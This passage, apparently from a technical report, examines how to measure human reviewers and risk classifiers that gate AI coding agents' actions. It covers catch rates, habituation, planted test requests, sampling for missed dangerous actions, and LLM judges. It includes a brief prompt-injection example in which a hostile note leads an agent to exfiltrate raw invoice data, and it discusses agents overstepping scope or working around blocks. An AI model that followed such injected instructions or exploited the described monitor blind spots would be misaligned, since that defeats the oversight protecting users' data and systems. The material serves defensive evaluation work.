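Rules written in advance gave the weakest protection. After adjustment, the group that wrote them blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the group asked about everything (95% interval 8 to 32 points). It also blocked 14.5 points less than the second group, but that difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later, without random assignment, but the results were similar when they were excluded.

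Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the assistant made a request. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran, participants had approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule. They also approved 24 of 56 actions that, before the session, they had said the assistant should never take. All three groups reported a strong sense of control, so a deployer can't use user satisfaction to judge how well an approval system protects people.

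### What the request tells the reviewer

A reviewer can't reject an action for a reason that the request leaves out. Suppose a user wants an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. A hostile note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv` and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the reviewer can spot the problem only by seeing the earlier steps.

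Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested four ways of presenting such requests. They assigned 20 volunteers to each, and every volunteer judged six harmless and six unsafe requests.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
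| The exact command as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last version quoted the user's restriction, stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, and linked to the steps that proved this. The reviewer still had to decide whether the action broke the restriction.

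The catch rate rose from 45% with the short description to 76% with the last version. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Rearranging them cut unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The last version also didn't help with harm that depended on several intermediate steps, where reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the log or the summary.

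These catch rates are probably higher than reviewers would achieve in ordinary work, because half the requests were unsafe and nobody had to keep reviewing for weeks. The summaries were also always correct. In a live system, software has to work out the consequence, and the monitor that Hossain and colleagues built for this detected 89% of violations in a separate test. A confident but incomplete summary might mislead a reviewer who would have found the problem in the log, but Hossain and colleagues have not tested this.

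Better requests also take about twice as long to judge. At 33 seconds each, 48 requests take about 26 minutes and 858 take almost eight hours. A company that lowers its threshold may therefore no longer be able to give reviewers enough information to decide well.

### Habit and rarity

Reviewers can also become more lenient over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for open-source projects. Over 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Between the first and last tenths, it rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%.

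The agents may have written better code by the end, in which case approving more of it was reasonable. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. They found that approval of code written by humans fell in the same projects over the same period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also wrote fewer comments than before, while those with stable rates commented about as much. This suggests that at least some reviewers were checking less. But reviewing finished code is a different task from approving a command, so the study is only indirect evidence about permission prompts.

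Research on visual search suggests that people also miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they aren't bored or tired. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, an early experiment by Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, and the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. The rarity of targets had a large effect on how much evidence people demanded before reporting one, but no reliable effect on how well they distinguished targets from other items. People demanded more evidence when targets were rare, which reduces false alarms and increases misses. Small studies tended to report larger effects, so publication bias may have exaggerated the average.

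The same thing could happen to a reviewer who approves hundreds of harmless requests between dangerous ones, but it isn't certain, because reading a command differs from searching an image. In some experiments where people sorted items without learning whether they were right, rarity had the opposite effect, and they began to put more borderline items in the rare category. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every decision increased the shift towards missing rare targets. A system that tells reviewers after each approval that nothing went wrong could therefore make them more lenient.

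### Thresholds for a reviewer who makes mistakes

A lower threshold gives reviewers more requests and a smaller share of dangerous ones, and both changes could lower the catch rate. In the earlier comparison, using only the first stage of Anthropic's classifier raised recall from 83% to 93.4% and the number of requests from 48 to 858 per 10,000 actions. If reach stays the same, the system stops more dangerous actions only when:

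0.934 × new catch rate > 0.83 × old catch rate

The gain disappears unless the reviewer's new catch rate is more than 0.83/0.934, or about 89%, of the old one. For example, a reviewer who catches 75% of the dangerous requests among 48 requests would have to catch at least 67% of them among 858.

The drops in the studies above were larger. In the early search experiment, the detection rate fell from 93% to 70%, or by about a quarter. If a reviewer's catch rate fell by the same proportion, from 75% to 56%, the stop rate would fall from 62% to about 53%, assuming full reach. The company would handle 810 more requests and stop fewer dangerous actions. In Anthropic's study, the catch rate fell by about 70% between early prompts and those after the fiftieth. Neither study used flagged requests, so a deployer should measure the catch rate at both request volumes before lowering the threshold.

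The cost rule also changes. The symbols are as before: p is the probability of danger, L the loss, c the cost of asking and F the cost of a needless block. If the reviewer's catch rate is r, asking still leaves an expected loss of p(1 − r)L from dangerous actions that the reviewer approves. Asking is cheaper than letting the action run when:

pL > c + p(1 − r)L, or p > c / (rL)

Asking is cheaper than blocking when:

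c + p(1 − r)L < (1 − p)F, or p < (F − c) / (F + (1 − r)L)

These formulas assume that the agent gives up after a block and that the reviewer never rejects a harmless request. At the earlier prices of $1 per question, $500 per dangerous action and $10 per needless block, asking is cheapest in the following ranges.

| Catch rate | Ask when the probability of danger is |
|---:|---|
| 100% | 0.2% to 90% |
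| 76% | 0.26% to 6.9% |
| 45% | 0.44% to 3.2% |
| 13.6% | 1.5% to 2.0% |
| 5% | never |

When the reviewer is less reliable, it is better to run more of the low-risk actions and block more of the high-risk ones without asking. The upper limit changes much more than the lower one, because an action that is probably dangerous shouldn't depend on a reviewer who might approve it. Asking is never the best choice if the reviewer's catch rate is below c/F + c/L, which is 10.2% with these values.

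Whether to block a flagged action or ask the reviewer depends just as much on the cost of a needless block. With a catch rate of 76%, blocking is cheaper than asking when the probability of danger is above 6.9%, and the two-stage classifier's flags average 17%. If a needless block cost $100 because it held up a software release, that limit would rise to 45%, and asking would be cheaper.

### Measuring the catch rate

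The share of requests that people approve does not reveal the catch rate. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of prompts. The 97% approval rate in Claude Code therefore doesn't by itself show that users miss dangerous actions, though Anthropic suggests that it partly reflects users approving by reflex. The higher rejection rate for plans, 39%, doesn't reveal the catch rate either, since people may reject a plan because they want different work done.

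To measure the catch rate, testers need requests that they know are dangerous, which they can plant among real requests. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way. A system called threat image projection adds a recorded X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and immediately learns whether it was a test. After finding a planted image, the screener checks the same bag again without it.

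*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at one European airport over four years. Screeners' scores on these images predicted whether they would catch real prohibited items that undercover testers carried through, which supports using planted tests to measure performance on real threats.

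A screener's score reached a reliability of 0.7 after about 100 planted images, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. This held only when the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than 10% of them. If a score has consequences for an individual, the recommended reliability is at least 0.8 and ideally above 0.9. Reaching 0.8 takes about 170 images and reaching 0.9 takes about 390, by the formula that Buser and colleagues used.

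Most approval systems will collect test results slowly. A team that receives 48 requests a day could plant three test requests every two days, about 3% of requests, and would need around three months of working days to reach 100 tests. If the team caught 60 of the 100, the 95% interval for its catch rate would be 50% to 69%. In many cases, that is precise enough to choose between asking a reviewer and blocking the action, but 20 tests each would be too few to rank five reviewers.

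The planted requests must look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta and colleagues, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images, and 34% of the images had a visible flaw or showed an implausible situation, such as a gun on top of a small purse. A similarly implausible request from an agent would be one to delete a customer database in the middle of editing a web page. Screeners who recognise a test will score better than they would on a real threat.

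A tester can avoid this by adapting recorded oversteps to sessions where an agent could plausibly attempt them, and planting them among real requests in the same format, with the reason the classifier usually gives. The system must not run a planted request, even if the reviewer approves it. After the reviewer answers, the system should explain the test and show the real request that the planted one replaced. Testers should also record how many harmless requests reviewers reject, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100%.

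Planted tests can change the behaviour they measure. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find rare letters on a screen and mixed in extra trials with known targets. The students then found more of the real targets, mainly because targets seemed more common. But when every planted target was the same letter, the students got better at finding that letter and not the other target letter.

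A reviewer who sees only planted database deletions may become more alert to deletions but not to data leaks, so the tests should cover every kind of action that meets the written definition of dangerous. The tests will affect the reviewer most when real dangers are rarest. If 41 daily requests include an average of 0.8 dangerous ones, planting two more would more than triple the number the reviewer should reject. The measured catch rate then applies only while the planting continues, so a company that tests for one month and stops can't assume the rate will last.

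Feedback on planted tests seems useful, even though feedback on every decision can increase misses. In the study by Becker and colleagues, the letter that appeared in a fifth of the extra trials became easier to find only when participants received feedback on those trials. The difference may be that feedback on planted tests reminds people that targets exist, while feedback on ordinary decisions mostly confirms that there was nothing to find.

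Planting tests may not be the best way to raise the catch rate, though. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted remedies. Only bursts of common targets with feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan. Yu and colleagues suggest sharing reviews among more people and having someone else check long runs of approvals. A second reviewer doubles the work, so adding one makes more sense for severe actions than for every flagged request.

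### Who should have the last word

The stop rate calculated from Anthropic's results depends heavily on who makes the final decision. If a person can overrule the classifier, the system stops only the commands that both reject, which was 13%. If a person can add refusals but can't cancel the classifier's, the system stops every command that either one rejects, which was 90% (943 of 1,053). Letting the classifier block commands without asking anyone stops 89%.

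Blocking flagged actions automatically makes sense when reviewers have a low catch rate and the agent can usually finish the task another way. Hossain and colleagues also tested their monitor this way. With one agent, automatic blocking reduced the number of attacks in which unsafe actions ran from 52 of 120 to 6. With another, the number fell from 58 to 7. Each agent completed only 4 fewer of the 120 harmless tasks. But when the monitor lost part of its record of earlier steps and blocked every action it couldn't assess, the completion rate for harmless tasks fell to 77%. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending these actions to a person, with a note of what is missing.

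There is still a good case for human judgement on high-stakes changes, and Anthropic recommends that users review changes to production infrastructure. The person responsible for a system often knows things that nobody has written down. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the rule that an out-of-scope action broke was nearly always missing from what the classifier could read, but a user would probably know whose files were involved. Anthropic's testers lacked this kind of knowledge because the projects weren't theirs. High-stakes changes are also few enough for someone to read each request properly, and wrongly blocking one can be expensive.

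In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted an agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. Many developers want to make these decisions, but none of these studies measured how well experienced engineers judge rare, high-stakes requests about their own systems. A company can measure this by planting such requests.

In the meantime, it can require both the classifier and a person to approve each operation on a short list of severe ones. If the classifier catches 89% of the dangerous operations and the person catches 76% of the rest, together they stop 97%. If the person catches only 5% of the rest, as Anthropic's testers did, together they stop 90%. The second check helps much more if the reviewer has information that the classifier lacks, such as who owns the data and whether a backup exists.

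Legitimate work sometimes needs an action that the classifier blocks. Anthropic offers no approval button for its strictest category, so a user who wants to send data outside the company must leave auto mode or run the command personally. This takes more effort than clicking "approve", so users are much less likely to allow the action out of habit.

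## Estimating misses in live use

A company that sends flagged actions to people soon has a long record of their decisions. The record shows how many flags were justified, but it doesn't include the dangerous actions that the classifier let run. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about three customers, reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a denial, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is working. But at the 0.4% false-alarm rate that Anthropic measured in March, about 10% of sessions with 26 checked actions would include a denial even if none of the actions were dangerous.

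### Verification bias

Medical researchers have the same problem, which they call verification bias, when only patients who test positive get the definitive examination. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example of 500 patients scanned for cancer.

| Scan | Patients | Had a biopsy | Biopsy found cancer |
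|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%. But only a tenth of the patients with normal scans had a biopsy, so the 5 cancers found there probably represent about 50. Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983 that scales up each row in this way:

recall = (100 × 50/75) / (100 × 50/75 + 400 × 5/40) = 67/117 = 57%

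The correction assumes that the scan result alone determined who had a biopsy. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) explains that in that case precision is unbiased even without a correction, but recall is not.

Suppose a risk classifier checks 100,000 actions and flags 500. People label every flagged action against the written definition and find 80 dangerous ones, so precision is 16%. Users also complain about 50 of the 99,500 unflagged actions, and 30 of those turn out to be dangerous. Counting only the labelled actions gives a recall of 80/110, or 73%. The Begg–Greenes correction would imply that 60% of all unflagged actions were dangerous, which is absurd. The correction fails because people examined those 50 actions after something had gone wrong. To estimate recall, the company needs to label a random sample of unflagged actions.

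### The elusion test

Lawyers already do this in large lawsuits, where software helps to find the relevant documents and nobody reads most of the rest. To check what the software missed, reviewers read a random sample of the discarded documents. They use the sample to estimate elusion, which *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) defines as false negatives (relevant documents that were discarded) divided by all the documents left unreviewed. *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown*, an article by the law firm Hunton, describes a US case in which the court found an elusion test reasonable and proportional.

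Suppose the company labels a random 3,000 of its 99,500 unflagged actions and finds nothing dangerous. By the rule of three, elusion could still be as high as 3/3,000, or 0.1%:

- dangerous actions missed: up to 0.1% × 99,500, or about 100
- recall: at least 80 / (80 + 100), or about 45%

Even with an elusion rate below 0.1%, the classifier may have missed more dangerous actions than it caught. The estimate is also fragile. If one of the 3,000 actions had been dangerous, it would have represented about 33 misses and lowered estimated recall from 100% to 71%. Cronin and Vickers found the same fragility in a published study of a cervical cancer test, where the reported corrected recall of 100% would have dropped to 70% if the test had missed one verified case.

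To show a higher recall, the company needs a sample of roughly this size, with nothing dangerous in it:

labels needed = 3 × unflagged actions / misses allowed

At 90% recall, 80 catches would come with about 9 misses, so the company would have to label about 34,000 actions, which would take more than 280 hours at 30 seconds each. (An exact calculation gives about 28,000 actions, because the sample is such a large part of the log.) Even a good classifier that had missed only 4 dangerous actions, for a recall of 95%, would probably fail the test, because a sample of 34,000 would include at least one of those misses about 81% of the time.

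Legal teams can use much smaller samples because relevant documents are more common. In an example from *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, published by the legal-discovery association ACEDS, reviewers find 3 relevant documents in a sample of 1,078, which implies that the review missed 60 to 810. It had already found about 4,000, so its recall is between 83% and 99%. The same sample result in the agent log would imply a recall between 9% and 57%, because the classifier caught only 80 dangerous actions.

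Rules of thumb from legal work can therefore mislead. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), many legal teams became fixated on samples of 2,399 documents, which give a margin of error of 2 percentage points on elusion. In the agent log, that margin is almost 2,000 actions. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticises vendors for implying that such a margin applies to recall.

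*Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) shows that the number of random labels needed to estimate recall grows in proportion to the rarity of what the classifier is meant to detect. If people had found only 8 dangerous actions among the flags, even one miss would put recall below 90%. To rule out a single miss with 95% confidence, the company would have to label 95% of the unflagged actions.

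The company should also relabel a sample of the flagged actions that reviewers approved. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* recommends the equivalent check for legal document review, because sampling only the discarded documents can overestimate recall. Actions that skipped the classifier need a separate sample, since the 99,500 includes only actions that the classifier processed.

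### Sampling where misses are likely

A random sample contains mostly actions that nobody would expect to be dangerous. The company can find more misses for the same effort by sampling more heavily from groups of actions that seem riskier. To estimate the total number of misses, it then weights each result by the inverse of its chance of selection. If it labels one in eight actions from a group, each dangerous action it finds there counts as eight.

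Suppose it divides the same 3,000 labels among three groups of unflagged actions:

| Unflagged actions | Number | Labelled | Weight | Dangerous actions found | Estimated misses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Risk score just below the threshold | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Other actions by high-impact tools | 8,000 | 1,000 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| Everything else | 90,000 | 500 | 180 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate is 28 misses, which gives a recall of 80/108, or 74%. If those 28 are the true misses, the estimate has a standard error of about 11. A random sample of 3,000 would have a standard error of about 30 and would usually contain at most one of the misses. Matching the weighted sample's precision would take about 20,000 random labels.

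If a two-stage classifier gives verdicts but no scores, actions flagged by the first stage and cleared by the second can serve as the group near the threshold. In Anthropic's March tests, the second stage cleared about 8% of ordinary tool calls this way, and such clearances accounted for about 60% of the misses on real oversteps. If live traffic is similar, labelling that 8% would reveal more than half of the misses.

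In published results, the number of labels saved varies widely. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) divided data into groups, sampled each group in proportion to its size, and favoured the cases that seemed most likely to be errors. On a set of handwritten digits with a 1% error rate, 100 labels chosen this way gave as precise an estimate as almost 900 random ones. On credit data, the gain was only about 40%. In a small breast cancer dataset, favouring likely errors without first forming groups was slightly worse than random sampling. These tests estimated overall error rates, which were much higher than one in 1,000 in every dataset.

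Weighted sampling fails when the classifier gives dangerous actions very low risk scores. Suppose there were 50 more dangerous actions among the 90,000 in the table. A sample of 500 would contain none of them about three times in four, and the company would then report a recall of 74% when the true figure was 51%. If the sample contained one, that single label would add 180 to the estimated number of misses and cut the estimated recall to 28%.

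Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, found this problem in data on 142,404 card transactions, 223 of them fraudulent. Their model gave 39 of the frauds a probability below 1%. They tested three methods that used the model to choose which transactions to label. With 2.5% of the transactions labelled, the methods' "95%" intervals contained the true fraud rate only 63% to 82% of the time, compared with 92% for random sampling. Wu and colleagues suspect that samples with none of the confidently missed frauds gave estimates that were too low and intervals that were too narrow. This happened even though all three methods spread half of their sampling probability evenly over the unlabelled transactions, so this precaution is not enough on its own.

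Large weights also magnify labelling mistakes. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study that used a model to find mentions of pregnancy in police crash reports, sampled 100 cases from one range of scores. If it had sampled only 15, one mislabelled case would have had a weight above 300 and dominated the result.

The company should therefore publish a worst-case limit alongside the weighted estimate. If it labels 500 of 90,000 actions and finds no misses, there could still be up to 540, so recall could be as low as 12%. That is a weaker guarantee than the random sample gave, even though the estimate is better. The company can tighten the limit by first removing actions that can't meet the written definition. If 80,000 of the 90,000 only read harmless project files, it can take all 500 labels from the other 10,000. Finding no misses there would limit the total in that group to about 60.

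### Labelling with a language model

A language model used as a labeler, which researchers call a judge, can label the whole log in a few hours. But a judge that wrongly marks 1% of harmless actions as dangerous would report about 1,000 misses among the 99,500 unflagged actions, even if the classifier had missed nothing. Counting those as real misses would put the classifier's recall at about 7%.

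The Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests, subtracts the false reports that the judge's error rates predict:

true share = (share the judge marks − its false-alarm rate) / (its recall − its false-alarm rate)

Suppose the classifier missed 20 dangerous actions, and the judge has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. It marks 18 of the 20 and about 995 harmless actions, or 1,013 in total. The correction recovers the right answer:

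(1.018% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 0.02%, or about 20 actions

This method works only if the company knows the false-alarm rate almost exactly. If it used 0.9%, it would estimate 132 misses and a recall of 38%, and if it used 1.1%, it would estimate a negative number of misses. Measuring the rate to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 38,000 labelled harmless actions, which is more than the elusion test for 90% recall needed.

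*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. In one of its examples, about 200 human labels give an interval less than 10 percentage points wide. That is useful for a model's benchmark score but too wide for estimating misses, because 10 percentage points of the unflagged actions is almost 10,000 actions.

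No correction can help if the judge never reports anything. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an automated quality check on an agent that takes food orders. The check flagged none of 100 conversations in which people confirmed 23 defects. In a later set of 220 conversations, the underlying model wrote notes about possible bugs in 125, but the check's pass-or-fail result didn't depend on the notes. Before trusting a judge, a tester should give it known dangerous actions and confirm that the final count includes its warnings.

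Prediction-powered inference takes a different approach, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced for combining a few true labels with many machine predictions. People label a random sample of the same traffic, and the company uses the sample to measure how far the judge's count is off:

true share = judge's share in the whole log − (judge's share in the sample − people's share in the sample)

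This method doesn't require the company to know the judge's error rates. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that with large samples the method is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction. But it requires the human-labelled sample to come from the same traffic. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction can still work when the mix of cases changes, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same.

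When misses are rare, though, a judge with a 1% false-alarm rate makes the basic method much worse than using no judge. With 3,000 human labels and 20 true misses, the human sample alone has a standard error of about 26 misses. Adding the judge raises it to about 180, because the judge's false alarms vary far more than the misses do. An improved version, PPI++, gives an unhelpful judge less weight, but by the formula in Chen, Lu and colleagues, it would reduce the number of human labels needed here by less than 2%. If the judge wrongly marked only one harmless action in 10,000, PPI++ would reduce that number by more than half.

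It is usually better to have people read the actions the judge marked. In the example, they would read 1,013 actions and find 18 real misses, so the classifier's recall is at most 82% (80/98). If the judge catches 90% of the classifier's misses, the classifier missed 20 actions in total (18/0.9) and its recall is 80%. If the judge catches only 30%, the classifier missed 60 and its recall is 57%. The judge's recall therefore has to be measured on actions the classifier missed, since both models may overlook the same things. A company with few such actions should also label a random sample of what the judge passed.

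People and models may also apply different standards. de Groot and colleagues describe a study of a test for elbow fractures in which patients who tested positive were due an X-ray and those who tested negative were due a follow-up phone call. Treating the two checks as equivalent made a negative result look more reassuring than it would have with X-rays alone. If people label the flagged actions and a model judge labels the unflagged ones, the recall estimate can be wrong for the same reason. The same people should label a sample of both groups without seeing the classifier's verdicts.

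### Anthropic's comparison of live sessions

Anthropic's comparison of auto mode with manual approval shows how hard these problems are to avoid in live data. In sessions from May and June 2026, the rate of serious unrequested harm was 6.3% with manual approval and 2.4% with auto mode. Anthropic found a gap at every level of severity it tested.

Both figures are shares of flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to share their data, and Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions its safety system flagged in each mode. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, of which 63 were flagged and seriously harmful. If the system flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions in total, the harm rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though flagged harmful sessions were equally common in both modes. This could happen if, for example, the system flagged sessions for dangerous attempts that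 auto mode had blocked. Dividing by all sessions would remove that distortion but would still leave out harmful sessions that the system never flagged.

Users also chose which mode to use. Vorwerck quotes an engineer at Gusto who leaves auto mode when working on production infrastructure and checks each tool call by hand. If many users do this, manual sessions will include more work in which a mistake can cause severe damage, and auto mode will look safer than it is. The bias could also go the other way, because auto mode sessions may run longer without interruption and so include more actions that could go wrong.

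A model graded the sessions, and Anthropic reports no human check of the grades. If the grader had a recall of 90% and wrongly marked 2% of sessions in both modes, the corrected rates would be 4.9% for manual sessions and 0.5% for auto mode, an even larger gap. If it had the same recall but wrongly marked 5% of manual sessions and only 1% of auto mode sessions, the corrected rates would be 1.5% and 1.6%. Different error rates are plausible because the user has approved the actions in a manual session, and the grader must decide whether clicking "approve" counts as an explicit request.

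Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case in which this kind of difference reversed a comparison. Judges graded two models' answers to biology questions and were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other. Applying the same correction to both models gave a confident result in favour of the less accurate one. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each group before comparing the groups.

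Anthropic also gives no session counts. Eight of 127 manual sessions and 3 of 125 auto mode sessions would produce the same percentages, and with counts that small, the difference could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.2). With 1,000 sessions in each group, the same difference would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

The result is weak evidence that auto mode causes less harm than manual approval. It agrees with the study of 1,053 testers, which is stronger evidence because auto mode and the testers judged the same commands. A better live comparison would randomly assign the default mode to users who agreed to take part, draw sessions from all traffic, and have people grade a sample without knowing which mode was used.

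### Silent running and pass marks

A deployer can do much of this work before anyone relies on the classifier. In a silent run, the classifier classifies live actions and its verdicts are recorded, but the existing controls still determine which actions are executed. Trębacz and colleagues did something similar when they scored Auto-review on recorded sessions from March 2026, before OpenAI used it internally.

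A silent run shows how many approval requests the classifier would produce with the company's own settings, and which actions never reach it. It also provides the scores for a weighted sample. But users' decisions during the run can't serve as labels. The agent also never receives a refusal, so the run can't show whether the agent would retry, find a workaround or give up. Testing that requires a second trial in a test environment with blocking turned on.

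The deployer should write down the pass marks before seeing any results. For example, it could require:

- no misses in 59 sealed test cases of severe actions, which supports a claim of 95% recall for them
- no more than 50 approval requests a day
- a logged verdict for every method of causing a listed outcome
- no dangerous actions in a random sample of 3,000 unflagged ones

The last requirement can expose a poor classifier, but it can't confirm high recall. If recall in the example were 50%, the sample would contain at least one of the 80 misses about 91% of the time. The plan should also state what happens after a failure, such as keeping manual approval for the tool involved.

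A test becomes unreliable if the company repeats it until the classifier passes. Lewis and colleagues show that legal teams who keep checking their estimated recall and stop as soon as it reaches the target will, on average, fall short of it. Tests of an agent system have a similar problem if the company draws a new sample of 3,000 actions every week and stops at the first pass. A classifier that misses 100 dangerous actions in every 100,000 has about a 5% chance of passing in any one week, but a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten weeks.

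### Retesting and signs of drift

A pass applies only to the system that the company tested. Each kind of change calls for a different test.

| Change | What may be different | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| New agent model | How often it oversteps, and in what ways | Fresh actions from the new agent, and a new unflagged sample |
| New classifier model or instructions | Verdicts on the same actions | Every old test case, compared one by one |
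| New tool | Kinds of harm missing from the test set, and routes around the classifier | New cases for that tool, and its log of verdicts |
| New standing rule or policy | Which actions reach the classifier, or which count as dangerous | All known dangerous actions, relabelled if the definition changed |

Comparing old cases one by one matters because an update can raise overall recall yet miss actions that the previous version caught. In one test in *STRAL* (2026), a study of software that screens security alerts, an updated screener gained 3,000 detections and lost 2,328 compared with the original. If an update misses a severe action that the previous version caught, the company may want to reject it even if total recall rises.

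Suppliers can also change a model or its instructions between releases. Replaying the same few dozen recorded actions every day, without executing them, can help the company detect such changes with little effort. Since verdicts vary from run to run, the company should first measure how many normally change.

In production, Trębacz and colleagues monitor how often Codex asks to leave the sandbox, how often the reviewer approves or rejects, how long reviews take, how often users override the reviewer, and which commands it flags most. These figures can reveal a change but are poor at detecting a fall in recall. If recall in the example fell from 80% to 40%, total flags would drop only from 500 to 460, which is within normal variation. Confirmed dangerous flags would halve from 80 to 40, so the company should track them separately.

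Even that drop has several possible explanations. The agent may be overstepping less, the classifier may have become more lenient, or a new standing rule may be letting actions skip the classifier. The company can replay the recorded actions to see whether the classifier's verdicts have changed, and check the log to see whether more actions are skipping it. If neither has changed, the company needs a new sample of unflagged actions to tell a safer agent from one that oversteps in ways the classifier doesn't recognise.

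Other warning signs are:

- more actions with scores just below the threshold
- tools or commands that were not in the test set
- more timeouts, refusals and unreadable verdicts
- more retries after a block
- more deleted files that users restore, or changes that they undo

Labelling 250 random unflagged actions a week spreads out the work and produces a sample of 3,000 every 12 weeks. The company can combine the weekly labels only if the agent, classifier, tools and rules stay the same. If it installs a new agent model after six weeks, it will have only 1,500 labels for the old system and must start again for the new one.
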